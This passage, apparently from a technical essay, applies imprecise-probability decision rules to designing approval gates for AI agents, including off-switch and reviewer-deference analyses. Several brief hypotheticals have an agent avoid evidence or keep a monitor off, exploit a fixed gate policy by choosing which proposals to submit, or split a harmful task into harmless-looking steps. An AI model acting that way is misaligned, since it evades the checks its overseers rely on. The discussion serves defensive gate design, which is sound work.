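Huntley and Troffaes compared two ways of solving such problems. One lists every complete plan and applies the decision rule once. The other, backward induction, starts at the final choices, discards the options the rule rejects, and repeats this at each earlier choice. They proved that the two methods agree for maximality and E-admissibility if every distribution in the set gives every state positive probability. The methods can disagree for Γ-maximin and interval dominance.

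This counts in favour of E-admissibility, though by less than it seems. After heads, E-admissibility permits either buying A or declining, so the person may follow the good plan but doesn't have to. Levi's tie-break by security agrees with Γ-maximin when there are only two options, so it would have them decline and take the loss that E-admissibility alone would have let them avoid.

### Committing to a whole plan

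One reply is to choose the best complete plan by Γ-maximin at the start and then follow it. The person waits, buys the selected bet and secures 0.15. People find it hard to stick to such plans, but engineers can write a policy into a gate before any reading arrives.

For the database change with the crude alarm, the plans are to always allow the change, always block it, or make the decision depend on the alarm. Always allowing it has expected utility 1.2 for every r. Allowing it only when the alarm is silent has expected utility 4.6 − 8(1 − r), which falls to −2.6 at r = 0.1. The best plan is therefore to ignore the alarm, which is sensible when nobody knows its direction.

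The plan is harder to defend when r is between 0.5 and 0.9. Obeying the alarm is then worth between 0.6 and 3.8, while ignoring it is still worth exactly 1.2. Since 1.2 is more than 0.6, the Γ-maximin plan lets the change through while the alarm is sounding, even though the gate's lowest expected utility for the change is then −4.9. The explanation is that the alarm might have been uninformative, which few operators would find reassuring. Applying the rule step by step means obeying the alarm, so the supposedly inconsistent procedure looks more prudent in this case.

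Planning also takes a lot of computation. An agent that needs ten approvals in a row, with one of two readings after each, has 1,023 possible decision points and about 10³⁰⁸ complete plans. And a plan covers only the readings that somebody anticipated.

### Rectangular sets

Another reply changes the credal set so that the two methods cannot disagree. A set is rectangular if its parts can be recombined freely. Take the probabilities of the first observation from one member, the conditional probabilities after one result from a second member, and those after another result from a third. In a rectangular set, the combination is always a member too. The lower expectation then satisfies

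L(X) = lowest over K of the sum, over each possible observation o, of P(o) × L(X | o).

The worst-case expected value of the whole plan is the lowest average of the worst-case expected values after each observation. Working backwards from the last choice therefore gives a plan whose worst-case expected value is as high as that of any other plan, so a person who updates each probability distribution in the set never regrets the plan.

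Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, credit Sarin and Wakker, and Epstein and Schneider, with the result that a maxmin decision maker is dynamically consistent exactly when the set of probabilities is rectangular. A dynamically consistent decision maker's later choices agree with their earlier plans. Bastianello, Faro and Santos treat the original set as a group of experts and add more experts until they reach the smallest rectangular set that contains them all.

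The set behind Seidenfeld's problem is not rectangular, because in each of its distributions E has the same probability after heads as after tails. Making it rectangular requires adding distributions in which E has probability 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails. Under those distributions, the selected bet wins with probability 0.25 whichever way the coin lands.

| Plan | Original set | Rectangular set |
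|---|---|---|
| Buy now for 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Wait, then buy for 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Wait, then decline | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Planning and step-by-step choice now agree on waiting and declining, but at a value of 0.05, because enlarging the set has removed the hedge that made the other plans attractive. The enlarged set contains distributions in which a fair coin is correlated with an unrelated event, though nobody believed they were correlated. In the dilation example, the enlarged set would give heads a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 before the colleague speaks. The evidence no longer widens this range because it is already at its widest. Likewise, the gate with the crude alarm would block the change before checking the alarm.

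Rectangularity also depends on the order in which evidence arrives. A set that is rectangular for a scan followed by a review may not be rectangular if the review comes first.

Despite these costs, the idea has been fruitful in control problems, because it makes them tractable. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states, with probabilities that depend on its current state and action, and collects a reward at each step. In a robust version, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain in a survey of related work, the transition probabilities or rewards come from a set, and the agent seeks the policy that does best against the least favourable model. They cite two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. If nature may choose the transition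 probabilities separately for each state and action, the value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = highest over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × lowest over K(s, a) of the expected V of the next state].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, K(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities for that state and action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A computer can solve this by repeating small minimisations, without listing whole plans.

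Choosing the worst case separately for each state is very pessimistic. An unknown fact, such as how a remote server treats old files, might harm the first step of a task if it turns out one way and the second step if it turns out the other. The recursion counts both harms, even though only one can occur. The model also keeps the same K(s, a) however many steps have gone well, so even a thousand harmless runs don't narrow the set unless the designer re-estimates it from outside the model.

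### Refusing the evidence

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rational person with imprecise beliefs may sometimes turn down free evidence. On their view, the person in Seidenfeld's problem makes no mistake. This person correctly predicts that they will decline the bet after seeing the coin, and given that prediction, buying now is the better of their two choices. Ramsey and Good's result assumes a single prior, so using it against someone who denies having one would beg the question.

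That seems a fair defence of the person, but a much weaker defence of a machine. An AI agent that used Γ-maximin to decide what to investigate could have a reason to skip a test, or to give up resources to keep a monitor off, because the result would make it too cautious later. Overseers want an agent to gather evidence before it acts. A designer who accepts this reply should therefore at least make certain checks compulsory, so that the rule doesn't decide whether to carry them out. The designer then has to accept that the gate will sometimes block actions it would have allowed without the evidence.

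### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning agents, keeps the good plan by changing the update rule instead of the set of distributions. Updating each distribution separately discards what would have happened on the branches that the observation ruled out, whereas the infra-Bayesian update still counts the value of those branches. A later section covers the theory's results about learning.

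In the finite version that Aryal and colleagues implement, each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b). The first part is a probability distribution μ with a scale factor λ, and the second is an offset b, an amount of value that past observations have already settled. A pair gives a payoff f the value λ × (expected f under μ) + b, and the lower expectation is the lowest value over all pairs. After an observation, each pair changes as follows:

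(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, so μL is the part of μ that remains. The payoff g is what the agent's plan would have earned on the other histories, and λμ((1 − L)g) is its expected contribution. A final rescaling restores the lower expectations of the constant payoffs 0 and 1 to 0 and 1. With only one pair, the result is ordinary Bayesian updating.

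Seidenfeld's problem provides a two-branch example. Adding 0.35 to every utility after the toss changes no decision there, and it turns the options into familiar ones: the selected bet pays 1 or 0, and declining is the old option C, which pays 0.4. The plan is to take A after heads and B after tails. The coin lands heads, which leaves half of each distribution's probability. Before rescaling, the values are:

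| | P(E) = 0.25 | P(E) = 0.75 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from B on the tails branch | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | |
| Take A | 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5 | 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take C | 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.575 | 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325 | 0.325 |

The agent takes A, as planned. Rescaling subtracts 0.125 and divides by 0.5, which turns the lowest values into 0.75 and 0.4 without changing their order. Under member-by-member updating, A would have been worth 0.25 and C 0.4. A low probability of E is still bad for A, but it would have been good for B on the other branch, and the offset accounts for this. The calculation needs only the two end points of the range because the update is linear and so creates no new extreme points. Aryal and colleagues rely on this to keep the agent's memory finite.

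The update doesn't determine the plan, however. If the agent intended to take C after tails, both offsets would be 0.2. After heads, the lowest value would then be 0.325 for A and 0.4 for C, so the agent would take C. Declining on both branches is therefore also self-consistent, though it is worth only 0.4 in advance, compared with 0.5 for the other plan. Someone still has to compare the plans before the first observation, so the method requires part of the computation that commitment does.

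Economists had found the same dependence earlier. Pires describes a family of updating rules from Gilboa and Schmeidler that fix an act h for the event that did not happen. After observing an event, the agent prefers f to g exactly when they earlier preferred "f if the event happens and h otherwise" to "g if the event happens and h otherwise". If preferences violate the sure-thing principle, the updated preference depends on h. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured letting h be the best possible prize, a pessimistic choice that amounts to keeping only the distributions that made the observation most likely. In Seidenfeld's problem, this rule keeps every distribution because they all give heads the same probability, so the person still declines. The person follows the good plan only if h is the bet they would have taken had the other event happened.

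The drawback of this consistency for a gate is that its verdict depends on events that did not occur. In the alarm example, a gate whose plan allows the change when the alarm is silent would also allow it when the alarm sounds, because the value of r that makes the alarm most worrying also makes silence most reassuring. To audit that verdict, an engineer would need a record of both the evidence the gate had at the time and what it would have done had the alarm stayed silent.

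## Many decisions at once: when separately cautious choices add up badly

In Seidenfeld's sequential problem, a person who follows Γ-maximin loses value because they are about to see how a coin lands. Separate cautious choices can also go wrong when nobody learns anything between them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, which someone offers in quick succession:

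- The bet against H loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise.
- The bet on H wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise.

A person who accepts both gains 5 whatever happens. But suppose the probability of H could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet against H then has a lowest expected value of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 15 = −7.5, and so does the bet on H, at the other end of the range. Refusing a bet is worth 0. Someone who applies Γ-maximin to each bet by itself therefore refuses both and gives up a certain 5. (Elga's own range is 0.1 to 0.8, which raises the worst case of the bet against H to −5 but leads to the same refusals.)

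Nobody with a single prior would refuse both bets. If H has probability p, the bet against H is worth 15 − 25p and the bet on H is worth 25p − 10. The first is positive when p is below 0.6 and the second when p is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. The cautious person refuses both only by treating H as very likely when judging the bet against it and very unlikely when judging the bet on it.

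A gate can make the same mistake with the server whose fault is in either the cache or the scheduler. Suppose an AI agent proposes a repair for each. The downtime for each repair is a loss of 10, and repairing the actual fault is worth 25, so each repair has a net value of either 15 or −10. Both would take effect at the next restart, so neither result is available when the gate evaluates the other repair. If the probability that the fault is in the cache is between 0.1 and 0.9, the gate calculates a worst-case expected value of −7.5 for each repair and blocks both. Making both repairs would have guaranteed a net gain of 5, because one of them would have fixed the fault and the total loss from downtime would have been 20.

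If the utilities of separate actions add up, judging each action separately can make a gate too strict but not too lax. The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations, so if every approved action has a lower expectation of at least 0, all of them together do too. This guarantee fails when actions interact, for example when an agent splits a harmful task into steps that are each harmless alone.

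### Looking ahead to the second bet

Elga drew a much stronger conclusion, that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. His main premise was that a rational person who knows both bets are coming, and whose opinion about H doesn't change, will accept at least one of them. He argued that every decision rule for imprecise probabilities either violates this requirement or has some other serious defect.

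Several philosophers replied that Γ-maximin satisfies the requirement if the person looks ahead. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule against Elga, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, gave a proof. With the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the reasoning starts from the second choice:

1. If the person has accepted the bet against H, adding the bet on H secures 5, while refusing it leaves them exposed to −7.5. They will accept.
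2. If they have refused the bet against H, the bet on H is worth −7.5 at worst and refusing is worth 0. They will refuse.
3. The first choice is therefore between both bets, worth 5, and neither, worth 0. They accept the first bet and then the second.

Chandler's proof covers any range for H. It assumes, among other things, that the person is sure they will choose rationally later, will remember their first choice and won't change their mind about H. Under these assumptions, E-admissibility and maximality can still permit refusing both bets, because they often leave the second choice open, so the person can't predict it. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument does not work against Γ-maximin. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele replied more broadly that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that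 people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices without them.

A person who looks ahead accepts the bet on H after taking the bet against it, but refuses the bet on H when it comes alone. Elga objected to other rules because they impose different requirements in situations that are alike in everything the person cares about. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, answers that this objection doesn't apply to Γ-maximin, because the worst case of accepting changes once the person holds the other bet. She still rejects the reply from foresight, arguing that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably, which conflicts with the assumption that they can predict their own later choices.

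This worry is less serious for a gate, since engineers can predict what fixed code will do. The agent's proposals are harder to predict. If the gate approves the cache repair and the scheduler repair never arrives, the operator's lowest expected utility is −7.5. If the second proposal arrives with probability q, whichever fault the server has, the lowest expected utility of approving the first is 5q − 7.5(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.6. It is simpler to let the agent submit both repairs as one proposal. Bradley (2019) points out in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that someone following Γ-maximin takes both bets when given a single choice between taking both, just one, or neither.

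### A rule that rejects its own use

Foresight is no help to a person who will face only one decision and doesn't yet know which. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, build an argument against Γ-maximin from this situation. They consider policies, which they call picking strategies. A policy specifies in advance which option to pick in each decision that might arise. Their argument has five steps:

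1. A decision theory applies to every choice, including the choice of a policy.
2. The value of a policy, given a decision and a state of the world, is the utility of the option it picks.
3. The person knows the odds of facing each decision, and finding out which one has arisen tells them nothing about the state.
4. For some odds, Γ-maximin rejects the policy of following Γ-maximin in each decision.
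5. A correct theory of rational choice cannot make it irrational to choose as the theory directs, so Γ-maximin is not correct.

The fourth step relies on a version of the Ellsberg urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A winning bet pays £10, and the bets that people usually avoid also pay a £1 bonus whatever colour is drawn.

| Decision | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
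|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | Black, with bonus | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Red or yellow, with bonus | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| 2 | Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Γ-maximin picks red in decision 1 and black or yellow in decision 2. Suppose the person is equally likely to face either decision and must choose a policy beforehand. The next table gives each policy's average over the two decisions.

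| Policy | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Γ-maximin in each decision | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the bonus in both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the bonus only in decision 2 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |
| Take the bonus only in decision 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |

For every colour, following Γ-maximin yields 5 and doing the opposite yields 6. A person who applies Γ-maximin to this table therefore chooses the policy of never following it. The gap can be larger, since the bonus could rise to almost £3.33 without changing either of the rule's picks.

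Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, describes the problem as one of delegation. Someone who uses a strongly self-undermining theory would not want anyone else who uses it to choose on their behalf. This is awkward for a rule used in a gate, because the gate's purpose is to choose on an operator's behalf.

### How general the result is

Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a more general result, so the worry doesn't depend on one contrived pair of decisions with convenient odds. Suppose the odds of facing each decision are known, and the decisions are varied enough that an expected-utility maximiser with any prior would be certain not to face a tie. Then any policy that Γ-maximin permits must agree with expected-utility maximisation under some single probability distribution, except in decisions that have probability zero. If Γ-maximin's verdicts on the separate decisions don't fit any single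 distribution in this way, Γ-maximin rejects the policy of following them.

The condition about ties holds, for example, when someone may buy a ticket that pays £1 if H is true, at a price not known in advance. Suppose every price from 0 to £1 is equally likely and the probability of H is between 0.25 and 0.75. Under Γ-maximin, the person buys below £0.25, as they would with a prior of 0.25, and this is also the best policy by Γ-maximin. But suppose half the offers are instead for tickets that pay £1 if H is false. Under Γ-maximin, the person buys those below £0.25 too, as they would with a prior of 0.75 for H, so no single prior gives both limits. With these limits, the person gains about £0.094 per offer on average. Applying Γ-maximin to policies instead sets both limits at £0.50, as if H had probability 0.5, and the average gain is £0.125.

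The example also shows that the problem doesn't arise if one distribution in the credal set is the worst for every proposal. Applying Γ-maximin to each proposal separately then yields the highest total expected utility under that distribution, and the total cannot be lower under any other, so applying the rule to the whole policy gives the same result. This happens, for example, when all of a gate's proposals get worse as the same probability of harm rises. The two methods can give different results only when the worst case for one proposal is a good case for another.

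E-admissibility and maximality do better because at least one policy made up of choices they permit separately is also permitted as a whole. Under either rule, a person can pick one distribution from the credal set and maximise expected utility by it in every decision, and the resulting policy is permitted too. In the urn example, E-admissibility permits all four options when the decisions are judged separately. When policies are judged as a whole, it rejects only the combination that Γ-maximin picks, red and black or yellow. No single distribution makes both choices best, because red is best only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and black or yellow is best only if that probability is at least 13/30. Maximality also rejects this combination if the two decisions are equally likely, but it rejects no policy if the chance of facing decision 1 is only 10%.

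The drawback is that supporters of E-admissibility have to coordinate their choices across decisions even though only one of them will occur, and they cannot in general toss a coin among the permitted options. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how such a view differs from letting people choose any reasonable prior and stick to it. Bradley finds a related tension in rules by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud. These rules require one distribution to support the whole sequence of choices. That requirement prevents refusing both of Elga's bets, but it also makes it impossible to justify the Ellsberg choices, which helped to motivate imprecise probabilities.

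### Do the premises hold for a gate?

A defender of Γ-maximin could deny the first step and restrict the rule to single acts. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that supporters present the rule as a general theory, and that a choice between policies can have the same probabilities and utilities as an ordinary choice between acts. This defence is even harder for the designer of a gate to use, because writing the gate's code is already a choice of policy.

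It is less obvious that the policy's average should matter to someone who decides only once. Someone who takes the bonus in both decisions never receives £6. If decision 1 comes up, they get £1 or £11, and in the worst case the chance of getting £11 is zero. They would receive the average only over many decisions that depend on the same unknown fact. So the argument is strongest against a gate that handles many related proposals, and weakest when there is only a single, irreversible action to judge.

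The fact must also be the same in both decisions. If each decision had its own urn, with its own unknown mixture, the worst mixtures would be no black balls in decision 1 and no yellow ones in decision 2. Taking both bonuses would then be worth only (1 + 4.33)/2 = 2.67 at worst, while following Γ-maximin would still be worth 5. An attacker who knows the mixture and controls which decision arises creates a similar difficulty. In both situations, applying Γ-maximin to a plan for both decisions gives the same choices as applying it to each decision separately.

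The person needs to know the odds fairly well, but not exactly. In the urn example, Γ-maximin recommends against its own policy whenever the chance of facing decision 1 is known to lie strictly between 0.35 and 0.65. If that chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, following Γ-maximin is worth 3.67 at worst and taking both bonuses only 2, so the rule again recommends its own policy. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that their general result assumes precise odds, but they still find it troubling that merely learning the odds would force someone to abandon the rule or their way of using it. A gate's operator may well be in that position, since they can learn from the logs how often each kind of proposal arrives.

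Another solution is to change how people revise their beliefs when they learn which decision they face. The infra-Bayesian update does something like this. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that such a change could restore agreement between the policy and the separate choices, but consider it a large concession, because learning which decision has arisen is no evidence about the state.

### Choosing the gate's policy

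The remaining reply is to commit to a whole policy in advance, as in Seidenfeld's problem. Pettigrew calls this resolute choice and lists it among the possible defences. In the urn example it secures the 6. But each decision under the resulting policy is one that a person with a single prior would make, with a probability of black between 7/30 and 13/30. The worst-case reasoning affects only the choice of that prior.

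The two methods can lead a gate to opposite verdicts on the same proposals. Suppose many servers run the same faulty release, the agent proposes one repair per server, and all the repairs take effect at the same restart. A gate that applies Γ-maximin to each proposal separately blocks them all, while a designer who applies it to the policy has to consider the mix of proposals. The table assumes the gate must treat all repairs of one kind alike.

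| Share of cache repairs | Lowest average utility of approving all | Γ-maximin policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | approve all |
| 60% | 0.5 | approve all |
| 80% | −3.5 | block all |
| 100% | −7.5 | block all |

The policy of approving everything is worthwhile only when cache repairs make up between 37.5% and 62.5% of proposals. An agent that knew of this policy could submit only cache repairs, and each approval would then have a lowest expected utility of −7.5. Fixing the policy in advance is therefore risky if the agent the gate is supposed to control chooses the mix of proposals.

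A safer method is to collect proposals into a batch and use Γ-maximin to choose among all possible selections from it. From eight cache repairs and two scheduler repairs, the rule would approve two of each, for a certain gain of 10. It would also drop any proposal that lowered the worst case of the selection, so an agent could not get a bad action through by bundling it with good ones. This method adds delay and computation, because the gate has to hold early proposals until the others arrive, and a batch of ten already has 1,024 possible selections.

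## Turning the rule into a gate

Many gates have to evaluate each proposal individually, as it arrives. In the simplest case, a Γ-maximin gate needs only one risk estimate, the proposal's upper probability of harm.

### The threshold for a single action

Suppose an action gains g if it is harmless and costs L if it is harmful, while blocking it is worth 0. If the probability of harm is p, allowing the action has expected utility (1 − p)g − pL. This falls as p rises, so it is lowest at the upper probability of harm, written p̄. Γ-maximin therefore admits the action exactly when

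(1 − p̄)g − p̄L ≥ 0, which is the same as p̄ ≤ g/(g + L).

For the database change, with g = 10 and L = 100, this is the 1/11 found earlier.

The threshold falls quickly as the possible loss grows. The last column of the table gives the number of test runs, all harmless, that would bring the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of harm below the threshold.

| Gain if harmless | Loss if harmful | Threshold | Harmless runs needed |
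|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.091 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0099 | 302 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0010 | 2,998 |

Two other kinds of gate can use the same credal set. A unanimity gate allows an action only if its expected utility is higher than the default's under every distribution in the set. A cap allows an action if its upper probability of harm is below a fixed limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail of this second kind, which a later section describes.

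When blocking is worth exactly 0, the unanimity gate gives the same verdicts as Γ-maximin, except in a tie, because an action's lowest expected utility is above 0 only if its expected utility is above 0 under every distribution. A cap on the upper probability of harm also gives the same verdicts if its limit is g/(g + L), where g is the action's possible gain and L its possible loss, but that limit differs from action to action. A single limit of 0.05 would admit an action with an upper probability of harm of 0.04 that could gain 10 or lose 10,000, even though its lowest expected utility is about −390. It would block an action with an upper probability of 0.06 that could gain 10 or lose only 1.

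### When blocking also has uncertain costs

The three gates can disagree when the default is risky too. Suppose an AI agent monitoring a factory proposes to shut down a pump that may be faulty. Shutting it down is worth 5 if it is faulty and −4 if it isn't. Leaving it on is worth −6 if it is faulty and 0 if it isn't. Based on the evidence, the probability of a fault is between 0.2 and 0.6.

| Probability of a fault | Shut down | Leave on | Difference |
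|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | −3.6 | 5 |

Γ-maximin compares the lowest value in each column, −2.2 for shutting down and −3.6 for leaving the pump on, so it shuts the pump down. The unanimity gate, with the running pump as its default, compares the two options under each distribution and leaves the pump on because shutting down can be worse by 1. A cap that counts a needless shutdown as harm also leaves the pump on at any limit below 0.8, because the probability of no fault could be as high as 0.8.

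A unanimity gate is never more permissive than Γ-maximin, because an option that is better under every distribution also has the higher worst-case expected value. The pump example shows that an option can have the higher worst case without being better under every distribution. Γ-maximin compares the value of shutting the pump down at a probability of 0.2 with the value of leaving it on at a probability of 0.6, even though the probability cannot be both.

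The expected difference between the options is 15p − 4, where p is now the probability of a fault. Shutting down is therefore better whenever p is above 4/15 (about 0.27). If new readings narrowed the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, the unanimity gate would shut the pump down. A cap of 0.5 on the probability of a needless shutdown would still block it, because that probability could be 0.7. The cap does not account for the damage a faulty pump does if nobody stops it.

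The economist Truman Bewley developed the unanimity rule as a theory of choice. His paper *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) drops the assumption that a person can rank any two options and adds an assumption of inertia, under which the person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer. Bewley says that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. Without inertia, the choice between two options that the person cannot rank would be arbitrary.

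A unanimity gate's decision therefore depends heavily on which action its designer chooses as the default. If the factory's rule were to stop the pump after any warning, the agent would have to propose keeping it on. Keeping it on could be worse than stopping by 5, so the same gate with the same evidence would stop the pump. Γ-maximin stops it under either rule. Bewley admits that the status quo is not obvious for someone who plans ahead, and offers three definitions. The first is whatever the person had planned to do before an unforeseen option appeared. An operator could use this definition for an agent that departs from an approved plan, but it helps little when the warning makes the old plan doubtful.

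Bewley also observes that someone who follows the worst-case rule would be very likely to buy insurance, whereas someone who follows the unanimity rule might not. Shutting down the pump is a kind of insurance against a fault. This favours Γ-maximin where the situation may already be dangerous and the proposed action would reduce the danger.

An advantage of the unanimity rule is that its verdict does not depend on losses that are the same whatever the gate does. Suppose the warning must come from either a faulty pump or a broken pipe, and a broken pipe causes a loss of 20 whether or not the pump runs. Including this loss lowers the utility of both options by 20 when the pump is sound. Their lowest expected utilities become −18.2 for shutting down and −17.2 for leaving the pump on, both at a fault probability of 0.2, so Γ-maximin now leaves it on. The difference between the options is still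 15p − 4, so the unanimity gate's verdict stays the same. Bewley notes more generally that if a person's circumstances differ between states, the worst-case rule may lead them to behave much like an expected-utility maximiser. Here the broken pipe makes 0.2 the worst-case fault probability for both options. A designer therefore has to include such background losses when using Γ-maximin but can leave them out when using unanimity.

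Researchers in machine learning and statistics have arrived at similar rules. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) judges a new policy by its worst-case difference from a baseline policy. Its method improves on the baseline where the model is accurate and falls back to the baseline elsewhere. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, but the paper's approximate algorithm did significantly better than standard approaches on several test problems. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers data in which a hidden factor may have influenced both who received a treatment and how they fared, so the data give only a range for the treatment's effect. If that range contains zero, the rule with the best worst-case improvement keeps the baseline decision. For the pump, the difference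 ranges from −1 to 5, so this rule would leave it on.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* proves that if a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all acts respects every unanimous judgement and obeys a strict version of the axiom of caution described earlier, it must be the Γ-maximin ranking. So a designer who wants one consistent ranking, and who puts the burden of proof on the action when the value of blocking is certain, is committed to shutting down the pump. A unanimity gate used for every proposal avoids this only by giving up the complete ranking and relying on a default, so it is not the same policy as Γ-maximin.

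### Asking a person

A gate can also refer a proposal to a person. Suppose asking about the database change lowers utility by 2 and the person always answers correctly. Asking is then worth 8 if the change is harmless, because the person approves it, and −2 if it is harmful, because the person refuses it. With a probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.15, the lowest expected utility of asking is 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 2 = 6.5. Blocking is worth 0, and the lowest expected utility of allowing the change is −6.5, so a gate using Γ-maximin asks the person.

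This option changes the threshold for acting without approval. If asking reduces expected value by c, Γ-maximin allows the action outright when p̄ is below c/L, blocks it when p̄ is above 1 − c/g, and requires approval when p̄ is between those values.

| Upper probability of harm | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | allow | allow |
| 0.02 to 0.091 | allow | ask |
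| 0.091 to 0.8 | block | ask |
| above 0.8 | block | block |

A reliable reviewer that can be consulted with little loss therefore makes the gate stricter about what the agent may do alone, but lets many more useful actions through in the end. For this action, asking the reviewer is worthwhile at some level of risk as long as the loss from asking is less than about 9.1.

Reviewers make mistakes, however. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of harmless changes and wrongly approves a share m of harmful ones, the lowest expected utility of asking becomes 6.5 − 8.5f − 15m. Asking a reviewer who refuses 5% of harmless changes is still better than blocking everything if they approve fewer than about 40% of harmful ones. But if a tired reviewer approves 95% of all changes, the figure falls to −8.2, which is worse than having no gate. The error rates are uncertain too, so the designer should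 use their highest plausible values and expect m to rise if the gate sends people too many questions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a simple model of this choice. A robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The paper shows that the robot has an incentive to let the person switch it off if the person is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

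Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add the step in which the robot learns the person's preferences from their earlier choices. They compare a new act that the robot recommends with the status quo. A rational person will pick whichever they value more, so deferring to the person is worth the better of the two in every case. Its expected value is therefore at least as high as that of either option, which makes deferring always optimal when the robot is uncertain. The argument carries over to Γ-maximin, because an option that is at least as good as both alternatives in every state also has a lowest expected utility at least as high as theirs.

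The result changes if the person is fallible. Benavoli and colleagues model this by adding random noise to the value that the person sees in each option, so that close comparisons often go wrong. If the robot has no uncertainty, deferring gives it a random mixture of the better and the worse option, and it never does best by deferring. If it is uncertain, the answer depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's noise. Suppose the robot expects the new act to be better than the status quo by 1, and the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, the gains over the status quo are:

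| Robot's uncertainty about the difference (standard deviation) | Gain from acting | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 |

A robot that is wrongly certain will override a person it should consult. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not build such systems on models that give only point predictions. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used a point estimate never deferred. Robots that approximated the full range of uncertainty in three different ways did defer, with only small differences between the three. If communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

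The argument supports representing uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the representation has to be a credal set. Benavoli and colleagues use a single prior and defend doing so. In their model, the person knows the preferences that the robot is unsure about, but a gate's reviewer may lack this advantage, since possibly nobody knows whether a new database change is harmful. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the person and the robot hold different beliefs about the world, a criticism they credit to Garber and colleagues.

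Benavoli and colleagues also worry that people may be unable to rank the options. Someone may value both speed and privacy, for example, without a fixed rate for trading one against the other. If a form offers only "approve" and "reject", they may weigh the two differently on different days and contradict themselves. Their answers then look like errors, and a robot without uncertainty will again refuse to defer. Benavoli and colleagues show that letting people say that two options are incomparable restores the earlier result, in the sense that no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person. They assume that such a person keeps the status quo unless the new act is better, which is Bewley's inertia. A gate's approval form should therefore include a third answer, and its designer should decide in advance what happens when a reviewer chooses it.

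The gate should also leave the final decision to the reviewer. If it treats the reviewer's answer as more evidence and applies Γ-maximin again, an answer of unknown reliability can widen the range of probabilities, as the crude alarm did in the earlier example. The gate might then block a change that the reviewer had approved.

### When waiting or stopping is safe

Asking a person is a safe default only if little goes wrong while the gate waits. For the pump, suppose using a reviewer's time lowers utility by 1, the reviewer is always right, and a fault does 3 units of extra damage during the wait. Asking then has a utility of 1 if there is a fault and −1 if there isn't, so its lowest expected utility is −0.6, which is better than the −2.2 for shutting down immediately. If the damage during the wait were more than 7, shutting down immediately would be better. The gate also needs an action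 for when nobody answers. For the pump, it should probably shut down after a fixed time.

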